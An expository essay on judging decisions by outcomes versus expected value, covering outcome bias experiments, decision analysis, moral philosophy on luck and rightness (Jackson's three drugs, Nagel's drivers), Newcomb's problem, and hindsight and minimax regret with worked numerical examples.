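# Judging decisions by their outcomes: hindsight regret, outcome bias and off-policy evaluation

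## What separates a good decision from a good outcome?

People can judge a decision by what the decision maker had reason to expect at the time, or by what happened afterwards. These standards often lead to different judgments, because most choices have several possible results and the decision maker doesn't control which one occurs. Courts face this problem in malpractice suits, and companies face it whenever a project fails and someone asks who approved it. Engineers also face it when they train a computer system, since they can score its actions by their predicted value or by their results.

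Decision theory, the study of rational choice, distinguishes between actions, states of the world and outcomes. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* illustrates these terms with Christopher Columbus, who in September 1492 could sail west from the Canary Islands or stay at home. Those were his *actions*. The *state of the world* is whatever the chooser does not control and may not know. For Columbus, this was whether there was a short sea route to the Far East, some other land to the west, or no land at all. An action and a state together determine an *outcome*. Sailing would have made Columbus rich and famous in the first state, famous but not rich in the second, and dead in the third, while staying at home would have left him as he was in all three. He estimated the distance to the Far East at 2,300 miles. The actual distance is about 12,200 miles, further than any ship of the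 time could carry provisions for, and he survived because he reached America first.

*Probability* measures how likely each state is, given what the chooser knows. *Utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The *expected value* of an action combines them:

expected value = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state × value of the outcome in that state)

Peterson calculates the average survival after a heart transplant for four imagined groups of patients. In the first group, 7.1% of patients live an average of 0.05 years after the operation. Another 7.8% live an average of 2.1 years, 13.9% live 3.9 years and 71.2% live 14.8 years. The overall average is about 11 years, against 1.5 years for a patient who declines. Yet about one patient in fourteen is in the first group and dies, on average, 18 days after the operation. For that patient the *realised value*,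 the value of the outcome that actually occurred, is 0.05 years. The patient still chose well *ex ante*, which means judged only on the information available before the outcome. An *ex post* judgement also takes the outcome into account, and by that measure the operation shortened the patient's life by more than a year.

### A sure $200 or a gamble

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the doctor really knew. To avoid this, Baron and Hershey (1988) used small sums of money in the third of the five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. A 25-year-old man with a steady job receives a letter inviting him to visit Quiet Pond Cottages, where he has been thinking of buying property. As a prize for visiting, he can choose either $200 or a gamble with an 80% chance of $300 and otherwise nothing. He must mail his choice in advance, and he will learn the gamble's result whichever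 option he chooses.

Suppose first that utility equals money, so that every dollar matters as much to him as the last. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $0 = $240 in expectation, and the sure option is worth $200. He should therefore gamble, even though he has a one in five chance of getting nothing.

He has two choices and the gamble has two results, so there are four cases. An outcome is "good" here if it paid him more than the other option would have on the same spin of the wheel, and "bad" if it paid him less.

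| | The gamble pays $300 (80%) | The gamble pays nothing (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| He gambles: good decision, expected value $240 | Wins $300. Good outcome | Wins nothing. Bad outcome |
| He takes the sure money: worse decision, expected value $200 | Has $200, could have had $300. Bad outcome | Has $200, could have had nothing. Good outcome |

The $200 in the bottom row counts as a bad outcome only by comparison with the $300 he passed up, a shortfall that decision theorists call regret. Taking the sure money is also a fairly mild example of a bad decision. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives a clearer one, in which a driver goes a year without car insurance, has no accident and gets no ticket. Peterson's example is the battle of Narva in 1700, where King Carl of Sweden led 8,000 men against a Russian army about ten times as large, with little to gain from winning. A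 blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won in under two hours.

Anyone can call the sure $200 the worse choice only as firmly as they can claim to know the man's utilities. If nothing has a value of 0 and $300 has a value of 100, the gamble is worth 80, and he should prefer the sure money if $200 is worth more than 80 to him. For example, if his utility grew with the square root of the money, $200 would be worth about 82, and the sure money would be the better choice. Baron and Hershey asked their participants to place the $200 on this scale. The verdict on a decision therefore depends on the chooser's values as well as the odds, but not on where the wheel stopped.

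### A decision as a bet

Decision analysts, who apply decision theory to practical problems in business and government, firmly reject judging decisions by their outcomes. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, in a passage that Baron and Hershey quote, that a decision is a bet, and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". He called this a very familiar elementary point. At Quiet Pond the stakes are $300, $200 and nothing, the odds are four to one, and the man knows all of this before he posts his letter.

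Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined the phrase "decision analysis", made the same distinction. By his definition, quoted in Training Magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision*, a good decision is logical given the decision maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, while a good outcome is profitable or otherwise highly valued.

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) defines a decision, unlike an intention, as a commitment of resources that the decision maker cannot revoke without some loss. It has four elements: information, alternatives, values, and the logic that combines them. A good decision is logically consistent with the information, alternatives and values that the decision maker brought to it. An analyst can write all of these down and judge whether the decision is good before anyone knows the result.

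In their teaching case, a firm called Positronics is bidding against one rival for a contract, unsure of the rival's bid and of its own costs. Of the available bids, $500,000 has the highest expected profit, $65,000. A bid of $700,000 has an expected profit of $45,000 and cannot lose money, while a bid of $300,000 has an expected loss of $100,000. On the book's probabilities, the $500,000 bid fails to win the contract 35% of the time, and about 16% of the time the firm wins the contract but loses $100,000. The best available bid therefore makes a profit slightly less than half the time, so a board that sacked managers for every bid that made no money would, more often than not, sack a manager who had chosen the best one.

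McNamee and Celona argue that judging people by results discourages them from taking any risk. If the man at Quiet Pond had a boss who punished him for coming home with nothing, he would take the $200 and give up $40 in expected value.

In this tradition, *decision quality* means the quality of a decision when it is made, whatever follows. McNamee and Celona measure it by six things: an appropriate frame (is this the right problem?), creative and doable alternatives, meaningful and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, correct reasoning, and commitment to action. The last item concerns organisations more than logic. According to Stanford MS&E's tribute to Howard, *Engineering good decisions*, the engineer Myron Tribus helped establish the idea after pressing decision analysts on their practice, because an organisation can be clear about the best action and still not carry it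 out.

The six-part list is in some tension with the test of consistency. Columbus's voyage may well have been consistent with his belief in a small Earth, so he could pass that test. He looks much worse by a test that demands reliable information, because the belief was wrong and some of his contemporaries did not share it. McNamee and Celona allow an evaluator to disagree with the decision maker's information, and even to prefer another alternative, and still call the decision good. They suggest rerunning the analysis with the evaluator's own information and filing the result as a kind of minority report. That is reasonable for a company, but it leaves open how much a decision maker ought to have found out, and an *ex ante* judge has to take some view on that. Some people say that no good decision can rest on inadequate knowledge. McNamee and Celona reply that gathering more information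 takes money and time, so waiting is another alternative to weigh. Some uncertainties can't be resolved until the results come in.

The most common objection is that results are what count in the real world. McNamee and Celona largely accept this for operational decisions, which are routine and involve little uncertainty. Competent choices there nearly always work out, so a bad result does suggest a mistake. But they still distinguish a good decision from a good outcome for decisions with significant uncertainty, which are mostly strategic.

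### What the judge does not know

Outcomes may also be worth considering more generally, because a judge seldom has the decision maker's view of the problem. Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. *Actor Information* is what only the decision maker knew when choosing. *Judge Information* is what only the judge knows when evaluating, which in the cases they consider includes the outcome. *Joint Information* is what both know.

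The case for using outcomes depends on how much Actor Information the judge is missing. Suppose a judge hears only that the man gave up $200 for a chance at $300 and came home with nothing. The judge has not seen the letter and thinks it was equally likely to offer an 80% or a 20% chance of winning. A 20% chance of $300 is worth $60, so giving up $200 for it would be a blunder. The loss was four times as likely under the poor odds as under the good ones, so the judge should raise the probability of a blunder from 50% to 80%. This inference is not biased. If the judge then reads the letter and learns that the chance of winning was 80%, the loss is no longer evidence of a blunder, because the gamble was worth $240.

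Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from badly made decisions. Outcomes are also more useful evidence when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. The presumption weakens as the judge learns more, and it disappears when the decision maker has no relevant information that the judge lacks. Baron and Hershey's experiment aimed to create that condition by letting participants assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the chooser had no more relevant information than they did. Ratings still moved with the result, and this could not reflect sensible guesses about hidden facts unless participants disbelieved what they were told. Outside the laboratory, a judge rarely gets such assurances. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that research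 on judgement by outcomes had failed to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that researchers can study the habit without settling that question.

A second legitimate use of outcomes is to learn about the odds. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck, but they would learn nothing by drawing one from an ordinary deck, whose composition is already known, and putting it back. Baron and Hershey point out that this kind of learning helps only within a sequence of similar decisions. It can improve the next choice from the unknown deck, but it doesn't make the previous choice wiser.

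### One choice, one person, one rule

Whether an evaluator is judging a decision or a person matters as much as the information. Someone judging a single decision asks whether that choice was sound. Someone judging a person is usually trying to predict future decisions. For example, a patient looking for a physician wants to know how well the physician will decide next time. One decision is weak evidence of that, even if the evaluator grades it perfectly, because careful and careless people alike make both good and bad choices.

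A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each situation. "Take whichever option has the higher expected value" and "toss a coin" are both policies. A policy's value is the average expected value of its actions across situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. A poor policy can still produce a good decision. For example, "always gamble" gives the better choice at Quiet Pond, but it would give a bad one if the chance of winning dropped to 20%. In his doctoral research, Howard also invented policy iteration, an early procedure for finding the policies that do best in the long run. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains systems by rewarding their actions, builds on it.

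The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) reports that poker players use the word "resulting" to criticize the habit of judging a play by who won the hand. The guide describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This is a little too simple, because the right choice also depends on how much each option could win or lose. At Quiet Pond, the sure $200 is the option most likely to pay something, but that alone doesn't make it the best choice.

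Average outcomes become more informative as a decision is repeated, because luck tends to average out while the difference in expected value remains. Suppose the man could accept the Quiet Pond offer repeatedly, with an independent spin each time. The result of one gamble typically differs from $240 by about $120 (its standard deviation), which is three times the $40 difference between the options. The average over n gambles typically differs from $240 by about $120 divided by the square root of n, or $12 after 100 gambles. A man who gambled once would do worse than the sure money 20% of the time. Over ten gambles he would do worse about 12% of the time, and over a hundred, less than one time in a thousand. His average winnings after a hundred gambles would therefore be good evidence that gambling is the better rule, even for an observer who had never seen the odds. About twenty of those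 gambles would have paid nothing, but the decisions to take them would have been as good as the others.

The calculation assumes that the odds stay fixed and that the observer knows what the sure option pays. In the Quiet Pond letter, the man is promised that he will learn the result of the gamble even if he turns it down. But McNamee and Celona observe that decision makers usually never find out what would have happened under the alternative they rejected.

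## Can an outcome make a decision right or wrong?

Decision analysts judge a choice by what the chooser knew at the time. Moral philosophers are more divided. Some think an act can be wrong simply because another available act would have turned out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines *actual consequentialism* as the view that an act's moral rightness depends only on its actual consequences, not those the agent foresaw, could have foreseen or intended. Its main rival makes rightness depend on expected value. Suppose a surgeon had recommended the heart transplant to one of the patients who died within weeks of it. Her advice would have been wrong under actual consequentialism but right under the expected-value view.

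### Wrong but not to blame

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the actual-value view in 1912 against what he thought was the most serious objection to it. A man takes every possible care to find the best course, but an accident nobody could have foreseen makes it turn out badly. It sounds outrageous to say that he acted wrongly. Moore replied that people confuse whether an act was right with whether the agent deserves blame. He agreed that nobody should blame the unlucky man, since blaming him would do no good, but argued that it doesn't follow that the man acted rightly. Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, credits Moore with the most famous use of this distinction between rightness and blame.

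Moore also accepted that someone does the right thing if she picks an option that she has every reason to think is worse and it turns out best by luck. She may still deserve the strongest condemnation for choosing it. He granted that an adviser would be justified in telling her beforehand that she ought to choose the option that looks best, but he denied that the adviser's statement had to be true.

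In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart proposed separate words for the two standards. He called an act *right* if it actually produces the best results, and *rational* if it is likely to do so on the evidence available to the agent. He kept *good* and *bad* mainly for agents and motives. In his example, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river to rescue a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. On Smart's account, the rescuer did the wrong thing from a good motive. Smart would still praise him, because the desire to save lives usually leads people to act rightly. He follows Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who distinguished the usefulness of an action from the usefulness of praising it.

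Smart applied the same distinction to the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. He held that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong, because it led to so much harm, but hardly blameworthy, because carelessness of that sort is usually trivial. The harm also depended on someone else's negligence, which had left the army one cannon short. Smart conceded that the blacksmith's action would not have been very wrong if the cannon had turned up. The wrongness of fitting a shoe badly therefore depends on whether a cannon arrived, which the blacksmith may have known nothing about. That is an odd way to use "wrong" if the word is supposed to help people decide what to do, although Smart can say that "rational" is the word for that purpose.

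Graham thinks the dispute is a real disagreement, though it may look like a verbal one that could be settled by giving each of the two standards its own word. He argues that a morally conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and the two sides disagree about which facts answer it.

### Jackson's three drugs

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, presented the case that has caused the most trouble for the actual-value view. Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, also traces the example to Donald Regan's 1980 work. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the condition but won't cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

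Feldman's *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) assigns numbers to a close variant in which the safe drug is certain to work but has uncomfortable side effects. The values below use Jackson's letters for the drugs, and B and C each have an even chance of being the cure.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
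| Give A | +75 | +75 | +75 |
| Give B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Give C | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Give nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should give A. But on the actual-value view, the right act is to give whichever of B and C is the cure, so giving A is wrong, and Jill knows this before she prescribes it. Ignorance could excuse Moore's unlucky man because he believed he was doing what was best, but Jill knows that A will not have the best outcome. Moore also thought it self-evident that nobody may knowingly do something that leaves the world worse than another available act would have. Jill does this when she gives A, yet she seems to be right to give it.

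The case also shows why Smart took care over the word "rational". He began with the rough idea that a rational person tries to perform the right act. Jill doesn't fit this description, because she chooses A knowing that it isn't the right act. Smart's more exact formula is that a rational person maximises the probable benefit, which he warned is different from probably maximising the benefit. Drug B has a 50% chance of being the best choice and A has no chance, yet A has the highest expected value. On Feldman's numbers, Jill should switch to B only if she becomes more than 87.5% sure that it is the cure, the point above which B's expected value exceeds A's 75.

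Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, sets out the argument that this case refutes the actual-value view. Jill should prescribe A, and if she should, she has a moral obligation to do so. The actual-value view implies that she has no such obligation, so it is false. The weak point is the move from "should" to "obligation". Suppose a better-informed colleague later tells Jill that B was the cure. She might well say, "I guess that means I should have prescribed drug B." Both uses of "should" sound true, so we can't tell from the word alone which act was her obligation.

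Spelman tries to repair the argument by asking whether Jill, after learning that B was the cure, would admit that she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. He thinks she obviously would not, and he concludes that she had no obligation to prescribe B. This is fairly weak support, because saying that someone violated an obligation usually implies some criticism, and followers of Moore have already said that Jill deserves none. Spelman's own view, that obligations depend on what the agent believes, also has a problem. He admits that it would make Hitler's order of genocide permissible if Hitler believed it was best. Other critics of the actual-value view avoid this problem by tying obligations to the agent's evidence, which a fanatic can't change just by being sincere.

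### Can the actual-value view survive?

Graham defended the actual-value side in 2010, as part of a broader claim that obligations depend on the facts and not on anyone's beliefs or evidence. According to Spelman, Graham replied to Jackson that the "should" in "Jill should prescribe A" is practical advice and has no bearing on her moral obligations. Spelman finds this implausible, and it is hard to believe that a doctor's duty not to gamble with a patient's life is merely practical. Graham also used an argument from W. D. Ross that when people learn something new and change their minds about what they ought to do, they usually think they have discovered what their obligation was all along. This fairly describes how people talk, but Mason notes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* that H. A. Prichard convinced Ross to change sides. According to Spelman, Mason also thinks that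 ordinary speech often favours the side Graham opposes.

Graham returns to the question in a later book with a different example. Gomez has lost her wallet, and Chen can help her look for it by turning on a light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch is harmless, but flipping it will set off a bomb that kills twenty people. Graham argues that critics of the actual-value view can't simply appeal to the intuition that Chen may flip the switch, because the view's defenders reject it. They classify her act as blameless wrongdoing, like mistakenly taking a stranger's identical jacket. They can even say that Chen would be blameworthy for *not* flipping the switch, since she thinks that it would help Gomez without harming anyone. This reply works well enough for Chen, who doesn't know about the bomb, but it is less helpful in the case of Jill, who knows that A is not the best drug.

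Another objection is that the actual-value view gives no guidance to people who are uncertain. Graham answers by comparing the view to hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonism makes no reference to anyone's beliefs or evidence, but a selfish person can still use it under uncertainty by entering the values it assigns to the possible outcomes into a decision theory. In the same way, Jill can weight the values in the table by their probabilities and choose A. A defender can add that some wrongs are much worse than others, so a conscientious doctor may knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one.

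That makes the actual-value view usable, but the choice between the drugs then depends on expected value. "Wrong" no longer means what a conscientious person avoids, which is how Graham first identified the disputed idea. He claims only a qualified defence of his position. He thinks none of the arguments against it is conclusive, but he allows that rightness may depend partly on the agent's perspective and partly on the facts.

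Many utilitarians moved to expected value because people seldom know which act will actually be best, but Feldman argues that expected value is even harder to find out. To calculate it, Jill would have to list all her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, then give every outcome a value and a probability. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs listed on one American website, and combinations of them take her alternatives into the millions. An outcome, strictly speaking, is a complete way the world might go afterwards. Jill can't put a number on one that Feldman imagines, in which a patient recovers, feels affectionate towards his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler.

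Some defenders of expected value reply that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman answers that the actual-value view can then use rough estimates too, because if people may guess which act has the highest expected value, they may also guess which one will actually turn out best.

This seriously weakens the claim that expected value is the practical option, but it weakens Jackson's case much less. A rough estimate of expected value is safer than a guess at the best actual result, because the estimate leads Jill to A, while the guess leads her to B or C and the patient dies half the time. Feldman accepts that calculating expected values can make sense in a medical case with few alternatives and published success rates, so he needn't advise Jill to guess. He denies that the same method suits every decision.

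He also denies that expected value measures blame. In one of his examples, a doctor who has been drinking keeps making mistakes in his sums, gives up, and hands over the first bottle in his drawer, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value. Another doctor looks up the figures and checks his work twice, but solar radiation disturbs his calculator and he prescribes the wrong treatment. Most people would blame the first doctor and excuse the second. Blame seems to depend on how responsibly a person decided, which can't be determined from the result or the expected value of the chosen act.

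The actual-value view has a further difficulty, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the drug case, the storyteller stipulates what B would have done. Outside such stories, there may be no definite fact about how the whole future would have gone if someone had acted differently. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers the view's foundations highly dubious and examines whether probabilities might rescue it.

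### Luck and blame

Moore and Smart assume that people can separate blame from results. In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called *Moral Luck* that questioned whether this is possible. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti because he thinks he can become a great artist there. The painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Williams thought that only success could justify the painter's choice, and that even then his family might have every right to resent him.

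Williams thought that only some bad results would count against the painter. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him from ever painting again, his project would have failed, but the failure would not show that he was wrong about himself. His choice turns out to be unjustified only if he paints and the work is no good. The example therefore gives less support than it first appears to the view that outcomes can make a decision right or wrong. Whether he had the talent was, at least in part, already a fact when he left, just as it was already a fact which of Jill's drugs was the cure. His success would reveal that fact. An *ex ante* judge can say that his decision was as good as the evidence of his talent at the time, and that his paintings later supplied better evidence.

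Nagel's best-known example is harder to treat in this way. Two drivers are equally drunk, and both swerve onto the pavement, but only the second hits a pedestrian, who dies. People blame the second driver far more, and the law punishes him far more severely, even though neither driver controlled whether anyone was there. This conflicts with a principle most people find obvious when they hear it, that nobody deserves more blame for something outside their control. Nagel didn't think applying the principle strictly would solve the problem. People don't control their upbringing, their temperament or the temptations they face either, so there would be very little left to blame anyone for.

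The usual reply is that the pedestrian's death changes what people know or what the driver owes, but not how blameworthy he is. In real cases a death is evidence of recklessness, since faster and drunker drivers kill more people, but Nagel stipulates that both drivers were equally reckless. The driver who killed someone also owes an apology and compensation, and he ought to feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a spectator wouldn't feel. Williams thought this feeling appropriate even for a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. According to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, the unlucky driver is responsible for more things than the lucky one, but not to a greater degree.

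These replies explain why a fair-minded person might treat the two drivers differently without blaming one of them more. They don't prove that the extra blame is a mistake, and someone who still feels that the driver who killed someone is guiltier hasn't contradicted himself. Experiments on blame can show how common that reaction is, but not whether it is justified.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

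Some philosophers judge whole theories of decision by their results. If people who follow one theory predictably end up richer than those who follow another, that looks like a good reason to prefer the first. The man at Quiet Pond could learn from a hundred gambles that gambling was the better rule, so perhaps decision theorists can learn which theory is better by comparing how much its followers win.

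The usual test is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor forecasts the choice and sets the contents of the opaque box, which can't change afterward. It puts in $1,000,000 if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

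| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about what to do. *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst, 2013) describes evidential theory as evaluating an act by the evidence it provides about the world, and causal theory as evaluating it by how likely it is to bring about good outcomes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the million is there, so its evidential expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. For taking both, it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential theory therefore recommends taking one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05%. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the player's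 choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, and whatever is there, taking both pays $1,000 more.

If a thousand people play each way, the one-boxers average about $990,000 and the two-boxers about $11,000. Everyone could have predicted this difference, so the one-boxers ask the two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?"

Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this doesn't make them rational. David Lewis, who used the taunt as the title of a 1981 paper, agreed. The opaque box was full for nearly all the one-boxers and empty for nearly all the two-boxers, who therefore had no million to win. Among players whose opaque box was full, those who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among players whose opaque box was empty.

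This reply shows that the difference in average wealth does not prove that one-boxing is rational. The reply doesn't prove that two-boxing is rational either, because saying that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational. Lewis admitted this, and thought that both sides could consistently keep their views.

Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the taunt around in *No Regrets* (2008). In his example, the Yankees play the Red Sox many times and win 90% of the games. Before each game, Mary must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win the bet or lose it.

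Evidential theory recommends the Red Sox every time. If Mary hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. Arntzenius argued that causal theory recommends the Yankees, because her bet can't affect the game and the Yankees usually win. These are the results over a thousand games:

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Total |
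|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 900 games, +$1 each | 100 games, −$2 each | +$700 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 100 games, +$2 each | 900 games, −$1 each | −$700 |

Now the evidential theorist is predictably poorer. If the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument refutes causal theory in Newcomb's problem, a similar argument seems to refute evidential theory here.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that the totals average over the wrong set of bets. Mary knows what the predictor has told her when she chooses, so the fair comparison is between bettors who have heard the same thing. In each column, the Red Sox bettor does better by a dollar. Ahmed and Price also argued that the story is subtly incoherent. One difficulty is that if Mary knows she always bets on the Yankees and hears that she is about to lose, she can infer that the Yankees will lose, which gives even a causal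 theorist a reason to switch.

Their first point is strong, but it closely resembles Lewis's defence of two-boxing. Lewis sorted players by what was in the box, and Ahmed and Price sort bettors by what they have heard. In both cases, the group that is richer overall does worse in every subgroup. But Mary knows which subgroup she is in, and the player in Newcomb's problem doesn't. An evidential theorist can reasonably treat that difference as decisive. A causal theorist has no reason to agree, because they care about what the choice can affect, whether or not the chooser can see it. The two sides have to agree on whom to compare before the winnings can settle their argument.

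Arntzenius's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's average winnings. He proposed that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. A one-boxer can foresee regret, because she will wish she had also taken the $1,000 in the other box whether the opaque box turns out to be full or empty. A two-boxer may wish the predictor had expected something else, but she won't wish she had left the $1,000 behind. Arntzenius still found fault with both causal and evidential decision theory, and he developed a different theory.

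Without careful wording, the principle would count Jill's choice as wrong. She can foresee that, once she learns which drug was the cure, she will wish she had given it, but she doesn't know whether that will be B or C, so there is no particular alternative that she knows she will prefer. A one-boxer does know which alternative she will prefer, but an evidential theorist can still defend one-boxing. The regret comes from holding the contents of the box fixed and asking what the other choice would have paid, which is how causal theorists already compare acts. Someone who rejects that comparison may be willing to accept foreseeable regret over $1,000 in exchange for an almost certain million.

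In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells tried to remove the unfairness. He accepted that the original argument fails against causal theory, because one-boxers and two-boxers face different opportunities. He then constructed a new problem in which, he argued, followers of both theories have the same opportunities, but followers of evidential theory still predictably end up poorer. If he is right, they can't excuse this by saying that the money was never available to them. Ahmed replied in 2020 that Wells's story can be read as four different decision problems, and that followers of evidential theory do at least as well as followers of causal theory in all four.

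## What does regret in hindsight measure?

Decision theorists measure *hindsight regret* as the value of the best available action, given what actually happened, minus the value of the action the person took. It is never negative, and it is zero if no other available action would have been better. People usually find out only afterwards whether they have anything to regret, but a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can foresee her regret before she chooses.

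At Quiet Pond, the man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. If he gambles and wins, he has no regret. If he gambles and loses, he could have had $200, so his regret is $200. If he takes the sure money, his regret is $100 when the gamble would have paid and zero otherwise.

| | The gamble pays $300 (80%) | The gamble pays nothing (20%) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gambles | $0 | $200 | 0.2 × $200 = $40 |
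| He takes the sure money | $100 | $0 | 0.8 × $100 = $80 |

Gambling has $40 less expected regret than the sure money, and its expected value is $40 higher. Someone who always knew where the wheel would stop would gamble when it was going to pay and take the $200 when it wasn't, averaging 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $200 = $280. An option's expected regret is this $280 minus its expected value, which is $280 − $240 = $40 for the gamble and $280 − $200 = $80 for the sure money. Because the $280 is the same for both options, minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value.

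In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage used the same subtraction but called the result "loss". He thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly suggested that people always find out what they lost. When they don't, nobody can calculate the regret in that particular case.

### What advance knowledge is worth

Suppose someone offers to tell the man where the wheel will stop before he posts his letter. With that information he averages $280, and without it he can average $240 by gambling, so he should pay up to $40 for it. This $40 is the *value of perfect information*, and it equals the gamble's expected regret. In general, perfect information is worth the expected regret of the best choice a person could make without it, as long as utility equals money.

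Less reliable information is worth less. Suppose the informant is right 90% of the time, whichever way the wheel is going to stop. The man gambles if he hears "it will pay" and takes the $200 if he hears "it won't". He then wins $300 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and takes the sure money with probability 0.26, for an average of $268, so the tip is worth $28. McNamee and Celona advised treating further research as one more alternative to weigh, and here no research could be worth more than $40. Regret can also remain after a good decision. The man's best choice has an expected regret of $40, and only knowledge he doesn't have could reduce it.

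### Minimising the largest regret

Expected regret requires probabilities, and some statisticians of Savage's time denied that one-off events have any. Abraham Wald had proposed that people without probabilities should choose the act whose worst result is least bad. Under the *minimax regret* rule, which decision theorists usually trace to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), they should choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

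At Quiet Pond, the largest possible regret is $200 for the gamble and $100 for the sure money. The rule therefore picks the sure $200, even though the gamble's expected value is $40 higher. The calculation doesn't use the 80% probability, so the rule would still pick the sure $200 if the gamble had a 99% chance of paying.

Savage also let people choose at random between acts. If the man gambles with probability one third, his average regret is about $67 whether or not the wheel would have paid, and no other mixture has a lower maximum average regret. Under the full rule, then, he should roll a die and gamble only on a one or a two. His expected payoff is then about $213, still $27 less than if he simply gambled.

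Savage used the example of a ladder to explain why he preferred the regret rule to Wald's rule, which judges each option by its worst expected result. A man suspects that his ladder is dangerous. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit of utility in any case. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Suppose he can test it for free, and the test is right 99% of the time. If he trusts the test and the ladder is defective, he has a 1% chance of losing 10 units instead of 1, so his expected result is −1.09. Always replacing the ladder guarantees −1, so under Wald's rule he should replace it whatever the test shows. Under the regret rule he should trust the test, because his expected regret is then at most 0.09, while replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

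But minimax regret also leads to odd choices. Savage imagined an even-money bet, made in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, but almost anyone would have been happy to bet against that prediction.

Herman Chernoff objected that someone following the rule may switch between two options when a third is added, even though they reject the third. Suppose Quiet Pond offers a third prize on the same wheel, which pays $450 if the gamble pays and costs the man $100 if it doesn't. If the gamble pays, regret is now measured against $450. The largest regret is now $250 for the sure money, $200 for the original gamble and $300 for the new prize. Choosing outright, without a die, the man would have taken the sure money before the third prize was offered. Under the same rule, he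 would now take the original gamble. Savage compared this to a customer who tells the butcher she will have duck instead of chicken because he has geese.

Savage accepted the objection, but replied that nobody he knew of claimed the rule selects the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb, most useful when the largest regret is small and a person doesn't trust their own probabilities. That person can reasonably say, "Whatever the truth is, this is the most I can lose." The man at Quiet Pond knows his odds exactly, so he has little reason to use the rule. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day.

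### Choosing in order to avoid regret

So far, regret has been a quantity that an outsider could calculate without knowing what the chooser feels. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people anticipate the feeling of regret and choose partly to avoid it. Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that money alone doesn't describe an outcome. Someone who wins nothing and learns that they could have had $200 is worse off than someone who simply wins nothing, and may give up some money to avoid that position. In *Regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden offered the idea as a theory of rational choice and also counted rejoicing, the pleasure of having chosen better than one might have.

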